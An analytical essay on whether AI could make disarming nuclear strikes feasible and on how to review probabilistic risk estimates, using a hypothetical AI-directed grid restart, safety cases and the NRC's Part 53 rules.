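There is little historical evidence on how leaders choose. On 21 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that an air strike could not guarantee the destruction of all the Soviet missiles in Cuba, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*. At a meeting of the military chiefs later that day, the head of the air force put the chances of "getting the known targets" at 90%, according to the department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. If he meant the chance for each target, and there were 30 independent targets, the chance of destroying them all would have been 4%.

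Kennedy's choice of a naval blockade fits the view that leaders want near-certainty, but he had other reasons for caution. His advisers agreed that military action would have to include an invasion of Cuba, and the planned conventional air strike would have hit one group of missiles and left the arsenal in the Soviet Union untouched. The United States also held back in the late 1940s, when no other country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so doubt about success cannot be the only thing that restrains leaders.

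A lack of tests does not always make people cautious, as NASA managers' confidence in the Shuttle showed. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, until experience brings their confidence into line with its performance, but nobody can gain that experience with disarming strikes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a strong case that the evidence could not justify near-certainty, but an overconfident or frightened leader might strike anyway.

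### Whether simulation can replace a trial

An attacker could simulate the strike many times, and better AI would make the simulations more detailed. Winter-Levy replies that a model of a rival's systems is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of them, which secrecy limits. Loss argues that nobody can confirm how well an AI would perform in such a strike without using it in one. Some of Loss's other doubts are dated because they concerned the image-recognition software of 2019, but this one would apply to any system.

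Planners of a disarming strike have no data from earlier strikes to check their simulations against, and their adversary can change its forces to defeat the attack. Simulations have helped American laboratories do without full tests of their warheads, but the laboratories can check their models against data from earlier explosions, and they don't face an opponent who is trying to make those models wrong.

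Models can also leave out a step. In 2017, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors were making nuclear weapons much harder to hide. Loss objected that their analysis left out identification, the step that had failed in Iraq, by assuming that anything a sensor captured would be correctly identified.

AI could improve a simulation by inventing more kinds of deception than human planners would think of, but it could not show which of them a rival had prepared. Exercises would provide useful evidence if one team hid by methods it chose and the other team had to predict its own success rate beforehand. Accurate predictions against many unfamiliar teams would strengthen the case for simulation, though a real opponent would have more time, money and secrecy than any exercise team.

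### How fast defenders adapt

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to keep up in most circumstances, because many countermeasures are simple. A country can build decoys or move its weapons more often without matching its rival's AI. AI may also help a defender design better deceptions.

Pimpale answers with a cost comparison. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends more than the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends less. The comparison leaves out cheaper countermeasures. A rival that could build a convincing decoy for $20,000 would still spend less than the country that had to shoot it down.

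The tenfold saving is also uncertain. Pimpale cites the accounts of two space-launch companies, in which research and administration make up roughly 50–70% of spending. If AI did all that work at no cost, total costs would fall to about 30–50% of their present level. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production costs by about 70–80%. Pimpale expects savings there too, since much of the price of specialised parts covers engineering and testing.

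Both sides can find some support in Cold War history. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy became better at tracking them than people generally recognise. But according to Winter-Levy, the Navy never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. The episode suggests that a defender can fall behind in one area for years, but that this need not leave it helpless.

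Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least sure about what would happen if AI improved from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. A rival could see new satellites or missile defences being built and begin to respond, but it might not notice that an AI had become much better at analysing information the attacker already collected. The attacker's armed forces would still need time to test the system and change their plans, so the danger depends on whether they adopted it faster than the rival discovered and countered it, and progress on AI benchmarks is weak evidence about the speed of either.

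### Fear of a strike that might fail

A disarming strike is hard to test, so its effect is uncertain. This uncertainty deters the attacker but alarms the defender. If a strike might destroy anywhere from 50% to 90% of a missile force, a cautious attacker plans for 50% and a cautious defender for 90%. Loss therefore suggests that beliefs about American AI may affect other countries' behaviour more than its real abilities do.

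A defender that fears a disarming strike can build more weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The defender can also prepare to retaliate faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take more ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. A third option is to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with its Dead Hand system. Each of these steps makes a successful disarming strike harder, but faster or automated retaliation also makes a false alarm more likely to start a war.

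Estimates of the danger can add to the fear. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. In 1983, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise. The paper attributes the scare partly to bias.

The two camps largely agree that AI could raise nuclear risks even without a reliable disarming strike. Pimpale expects shorter decision times and a higher risk of war before anyone has built the means for such a strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who doubt that it could ever be reliable, also warn of arms races and accidents. They recommend that governments check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, keep communication channels open with rivals, and avoid describing AI as a wonder weapon. Horowitz's analysis supports the first measure, because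 a country that is more confident it could still retaliate has less reason to hand dangerous decisions to a machine.

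## Reviewing an estimate and deciding what to use it for

The person acting on an estimate usually did not make it and may know less about the system than the analysts who did, but can still find most serious faults by working through seven checks. The order matters because examining the range around a figure is pointless if nobody has defined what counts as failure.

| Check | Sign that it has failed | Example from a grid restart |
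|---|---|---|
| The analyst has defined the end state | Two readers disagree about whether an outcome counts as failure | A restart that takes 30 hours |
| Every number has a source | A figure comes with no test, record or named expert | "The approver misses 1 in 10" |
| Test conditions match real use | The tests covered another version, easier cases or shorter runs | One-hour drills for a 16-hour restart |
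| The analyst has argued for independence | The analyst multiplies miss rates without discussing shared causes | Both checks rely on the same network map |
| The total includes an allowance for omissions | The total is exactly the sum of the listed paths | A total that covers only the AI's errors |
| The analyst reports a range | The result is a single, precise figure | "1.98%" |
| Outsiders have tried to break the estimate | Every reviewer worked on it, or the review changed nothing | The AI's developer is the only reviewer |

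The 2.0% estimate for the grid example passes only the first check. Its starting figures are invented, it assumes independence, and it has no range and no allowance for omissions.

A reviewer with little time can check the sources of the few numbers that affect the result most. If the analyst cannot produce the test report or record behind one of them, the reviewer has reason to doubt the other numbers too.

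The third check often fails in ways that a long clean record hides. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run correctly for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They also point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours. Many short drills would therefore provide little evidence of how the restart AI behaves in its sixteenth hour.

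A range is useful only if the analyst has not already padded the inputs. An analyst who doubled all three error rates in the grid example "to be safe" would report a 15% chance of failure instead of 2.0%. A manager who then added a margin would not know how much caution the figure already included. Siu and colleagues quote a 1991 warning from the NRC's reactor safety committee that if analysts and regulators both add caution, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered". Analysts should use realistic inputs and leave any safety margin to whoever makes the decision.

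For the last check, the planner can ask two outside reviewers to look for flaws separately. Suppose the first finds 10, the second finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the flaws that the first one found. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, and the two have found 14 of them. The true number is probably higher, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws.

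### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis measures how the result changes when one input is changed at a time. In the grid example, doubling any of the three error rates roughly doubles the chance of failure, so changing each by the same factor cannot show which one needs more study. Varying each input across the range that the evidence allows is more useful. The table does this with test results and human-error figures like those in earlier sections.

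| Input | Range | Chance of a failed restart |
|---|---|---|
| First AI's error rate, from 100 errors in 10,000 practice orders | 0.8% to 1.2% | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| Second AI's miss rate, from 10 misses in 100 planted errors | 5% to 18% | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| Human approver's miss rate, from THERP's range for a checker | 2% to 50% | 0.4% to 9.5% |
| Human approver's dependence on the second AI | Zero to complete | 2.0% to 18% |

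Testing whether the human catches the errors that the second AI misses would narrow the estimate most, because it measures the last two inputs together. More tests of the first AI would hardly narrow the estimate.

Importance measures show how much the result depends on one part of the system. Analysts commonly use three:

Risk achievement worth = risk if the part always failed ÷ present risk

Risk reduction worth = present risk ÷ risk if the part never failed

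Fussell–Vesely importance = share of the present risk from cut sets that include the part's failure

Without the human approver, the chance of a failed restart would be 18%. The approver's risk achievement worth, which is that chance divided by the estimate with the approver in place, is about 9 using the 2.0% estimate, which assumes independence, but only 1.7 using the 10% estimate, which assumes that the human's misses depend heavily on the second AI's. Nobody has tested which assumption is right.

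We can be more confident in the decision to keep the approver than in either ratio. Removing the approver would add 16 percentage points to the chance of failure under independence and 8 under high dependence. If a failed restart costs $500 million, as in the earlier example of the hardware lock, the approver prevents an expected loss of about $81 million in the first case and $39 million in the second, both far more than one operator costs. The approver would add almost nothing only if dependence were nearly complete.

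Software that calculates these measures can give misleading results when safeguards depend on each other. To measure how important the second AI is, an analyst might set its miss rate to 100% and leave the human's at 55%, which gives a 67% chance of failure. But the 55% applies only to errors that the second AI has missed. Without the second AI, the human would also see the easy errors and would miss about 10% of all errors, so the correct figure is 18%.

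The measures are also useful for different decisions. Suppose physical interlocks block 80% of the wrong actions that get past both checks and fail once in 1,000 demands. They cut the chance of a failed restart from 2.0% to 0.4%, so their risk achievement worth is about 5. Making them never fail would hardly lower the remaining risk, because their failures account for only 0.4% of it. The planner should protect and maintain the interlocks, and spend the improvement budget on the dangers they do not cover.

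### What the estimate can be used for

Ranking weak points requires the least accuracy. If an analyst has underestimated every danger by a factor of ten, the order stays the same. The NRC ranks reported reactor incidents by the calculated chance that each would have led to core damage, and it generally sends a larger inspection team when that chance is higher. A ranking fails when the error affects one item more than the others. Suppose an analyst puts equipment faults at 3% and AI errors at 2%. If correcting for dependence between the checks raises the figure for AI errors to 10%, the order reverses.

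Comparisons between similar designs are also fairly robust, though an error can change how much better one of them looks. Suppose plan A has an estimated 2% chance of failure and plan B has 1%. If both figures are five times too low, the true chances are about 10% and 5%, and plan B still halves the risk. If the analyst instead missed a danger that adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard of both plans, the true chances are about 11% and 10%. Plan B is still better by about one percentage point, but it no longer halves the risk.

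When two designs differ in kind, the errors in their estimates do not cancel in a comparison. Suppose experienced operators could restart the grid without the AI, with a 5% chance of failure estimated from a long record. The AI-directed restart looks safer, with an estimated 2.0% chance of failure. But if unmodelled pathways add four times the modelled risk to the AI's plan and nothing to the operators', the AI's figure rises to nearly 10%, and the operators' plan is better.

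Whether a risk meets a fixed limit, such as one of the NRC's safety goals, depends on its absolute size. Siu and colleagues explain that, under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people near a plant already face from other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Both added risks are hard to calculate, so the agency usually uses two substitutes, the frequency of core damage and the frequency of a large release of radioactive material before people can be protected.

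The NRC compares the mean of the analyst's range with its guidelines for these frequencies. Its staff considered also requiring a second figure, such as the 90th percentile, but chose the mean alone. As in the hardware-lock example, the mean can exceed a limit even when the true figure is probably below it. In the grid example, a planner who considered independence and high dependence equally likely would average 2.0% and 10% to get about 6%. This exceeds a 5% limit, even though the planner thinks there is an even chance that the true figure is well below it.

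Approving a one-off operation is the most demanding use. The planner needs the absolute chance of failure, the cost of failure and the prospects of the best alternative. Suppose the AI would save $50 million by restoring power sooner than the operators, whose plan has a 5% chance of a failure that costs $500 million. The AI's plan has the lower expected cost if its chance of failure is below 15%:

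0.05 + 50/500 = 0.15

The estimates of 2.0% and 10% both favour the AI. Allowing for failures that nobody modelled raises the 10% to between 20% and 42% for margin ratios of 1 to 4, which favours the operators. The decision therefore depends on the allowance, which is the figure with the weakest evidence. The planner could instead let the AI restart one isolated section while operators stand ready to take over, which would limit the damage from a failure and produce evidence for the next decision.

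### Whether to state a number at all

Nuclear regulators have long used PRA alongside fixed design rules. The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that it never bases a decision on PRA results alone. It also considers safety margins, monitoring, compliance with existing rules, and defence in depth, which is the use of several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one.

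The single failure criterion, a traditional rule for nuclear reactors, requires safety systems to keep working after any one component fails. A similar rule for the grid might require that no single fault can let a wrong order pass both checks. Applying it would show that the shared network map is a weakness, without anyone having to estimate how often the map is wrong. But such a rule treats likely and unlikely faults alike, which is one reason the NRC gives for leaving the criterion out of *Part 53*, its newest licensing rules.

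PRA can show where fixed rules are too weak or too strict. It led the NRC to require in 1988 that reactors be able to keep their cores cool for a set period without alternating-current power. It also led the agency to relax some requirements for controlling explosive gas after an accident, because the required measures would not have worked in the accidents that mattered most. Analysts could have reached both conclusions even if their estimate of total risk had been several times too low.

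Daniels and Tudor object to failure rates for software because a program with a fault always fails in the same circumstances. In one of their examples, a program works 65,535 times and then fails because a counter has reached its limit. The standards they compare treat such rates differently. DO-178C, a 2011 standard for aircraft software, says that developing software to one of its levels does not justify assigning it a failure rate. IEC 61508, a 2010 general standard for safety-related electronics, includes a table of how much failure-free use supports each of its own levels. For equipment that acts only on demand, the strictest level requires 300,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence.

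Supporters of failure rates reply that although the program may be predictable, its inputs are not, so nobody knows when it will encounter the circumstances in which it fails. This is a good reason to measure an AI that gets 1 in 100 orders wrong, since refusing to state the rate would discard useful evidence. No realistic test could support a claim such as one failure in a billion, however, so the argument is a poor defence of it. Stating a very small number can also do harm that saying "unknown" would not, because people may rely on the number and remove other safeguards.

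Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raise a different objection, that a risk estimate cannot show a system is safe enough until society has decided how much risk it will accept. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), draws on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who thought that in a democracy the technical expert's role ends with measuring the risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year and a design target of 1 per 100 million. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies are setting their own limits instead of leaving that decision to society, and are using terms from safety engineering for claims that nobody can verify.

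They also reject average human performance as the standard for an AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. This is a fair caution about the comparison with the grid operators, whose 5% comes from a kind of failure that planners know how to handle. But during a blackout someone has to choose between the available plans, and an estimate for each plan is better than none if the estimate's weaknesses are stated.

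### Safety cases

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system argue step by step that it is safe enough for a particular use, and give evidence for each claim. The top claim might be that the AI can be allowed to direct this restart with both checks in place. The supporting claims would be that the tests covered real blackout conditions, the human can catch errors the second AI misses, the interlocks stop the most dangerous orders, nobody has changed either AI since the tests, and operators can take over in time. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, which is harder to do when given only a percentage.

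A safety case suits evidence that does not fit easily into a PRA, such as a mathematical proof about an interlock, but it can also hide gaps. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases do not aim to cover every way a system could cause harm or to estimate how likely each one is. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases and warn against replacing a risk model with a safety case.

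Stating confidence in a safety case also reintroduces numerical probabilities. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the five supporting claims. If doubts about the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 77%. Even if the doubts are not independent, that chance is at least 75%, because the chance that any claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the five 5% doubts. A reader who saw "95% confidence" beside every claim could easily overlook how much lower the combined confidence is. If the safety case supports a 1% chance of failure when all the claims are true, and the planner cautiously assumes certain failure when any is false, the chance of failure could be as high as 26%.

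That figure is too pessimistic to use as a forecast, since an untrue claim would not always ruin the restart, but it shows which claims need more work. Raising confidence in all five to 99% would lower the worst case to about 6%.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose a simpler version for military AI. The US military rates new technology from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in real operations). They argue that an AI could reach level 7, a working prototype in an operational setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their framework would add five gates, each with a minimum standard. One, "justified confidence", requires evidence from tests in varied and hostile conditions, including tests with the system's intended users. The others cover the AI's goals, the organisation's oversight, the data and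 the users' training. Separate gates prevent a high score in one area from making up for a failure in another, but someone still has to set each minimum. A 5% error rate might be acceptable for a system that advises a commander but not for one that controls a weapon.

### Rules and practice in 2025 and 2026

American nuclear regulation gave PRA a larger role in 2026. The NRC approved new licensing rules, Part 53, on 25 March, and they took effect on 29 April. Companies can still choose the older rules. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes PRA as largely complementary under the older rules and central under the new ones, where it helps decide which equipment counts as safety-related and how to plan for emergencies.

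Part 53 still combines probabilities with fixed requirements. *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*, in the continuously updated online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires each plant to have a PRA or another systematic evaluation of risk, which its owner must update at least every five years. The owner must also analyse a set of serious accidents by deterministic methods, which assume that each accident happens, however unlikely it is. In this analysis, the owner can count only on safety-related equipment and approved human actions, and must follow each accident to a safe, stable end state.

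The rules do not set a numerical limit on total risk. eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires only that a plant meet risk objectives that the applicant proposes and that are "acceptable to" the NRC. This leaves room for unusual designs, but neither the public nor the applicant can tell from the rule how safe a plant must be. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that the rules still fall short of a fully risk-informed approach. The institute is a think tank that supports nuclear power, and its criticism is the opposite of that made by most critics of PRA.

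In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed wider use of numerical estimates. Reactor designers would sort accidents into categories partly by how often their starting events occur, and rarer events would need less cautious analysis. Some events that existing rules do not specifically cover could be excluded entirely as not credible. Plant owners could also use calculated risk to show that a plant change raises risk only minimally.

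A cut-off based on the frequency of starting events is easier to defend than one based on the frequency of whole accidents, because starting events are more common and analysts can count many of them. Analysts still have to extrapolate to estimate the rarest ones. Suppose a hypothetical cut-off is 1 in 100,000 per year, and analysts estimate an event's frequency at 1 in 200,000 per year with an error factor of 10. If the uncertainty is lognormal, there is a 31% chance that the event's true frequency is above the cut-off. A reviewer should therefore ask how far below the cut-off each excluded event is, and how uncertain its frequency is.

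AI has no comparable system. Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of other risks. They want the same combination for AI, but the fixed guarantees are hard to provide because developers cannot fully explain how their models reach a decision. For a bounded task like the grid restart, engineers can build some of the guarantees into equipment outside the AI, such as interlocks.

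The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to model systemic risks. At the end of that year, Touzet and colleagues found that AI developers' published risk estimates mostly measured what their models could do. Such a measurement is an input to a risk estimate. In the grid example, the equivalent is the first AI's error rate of 1 in 100, which is consistent with anything from a 2% to an 87% chance of a failed restart, depending on what the checks catch. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model complete paths to harm, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Governments would first have to agree on those limits.
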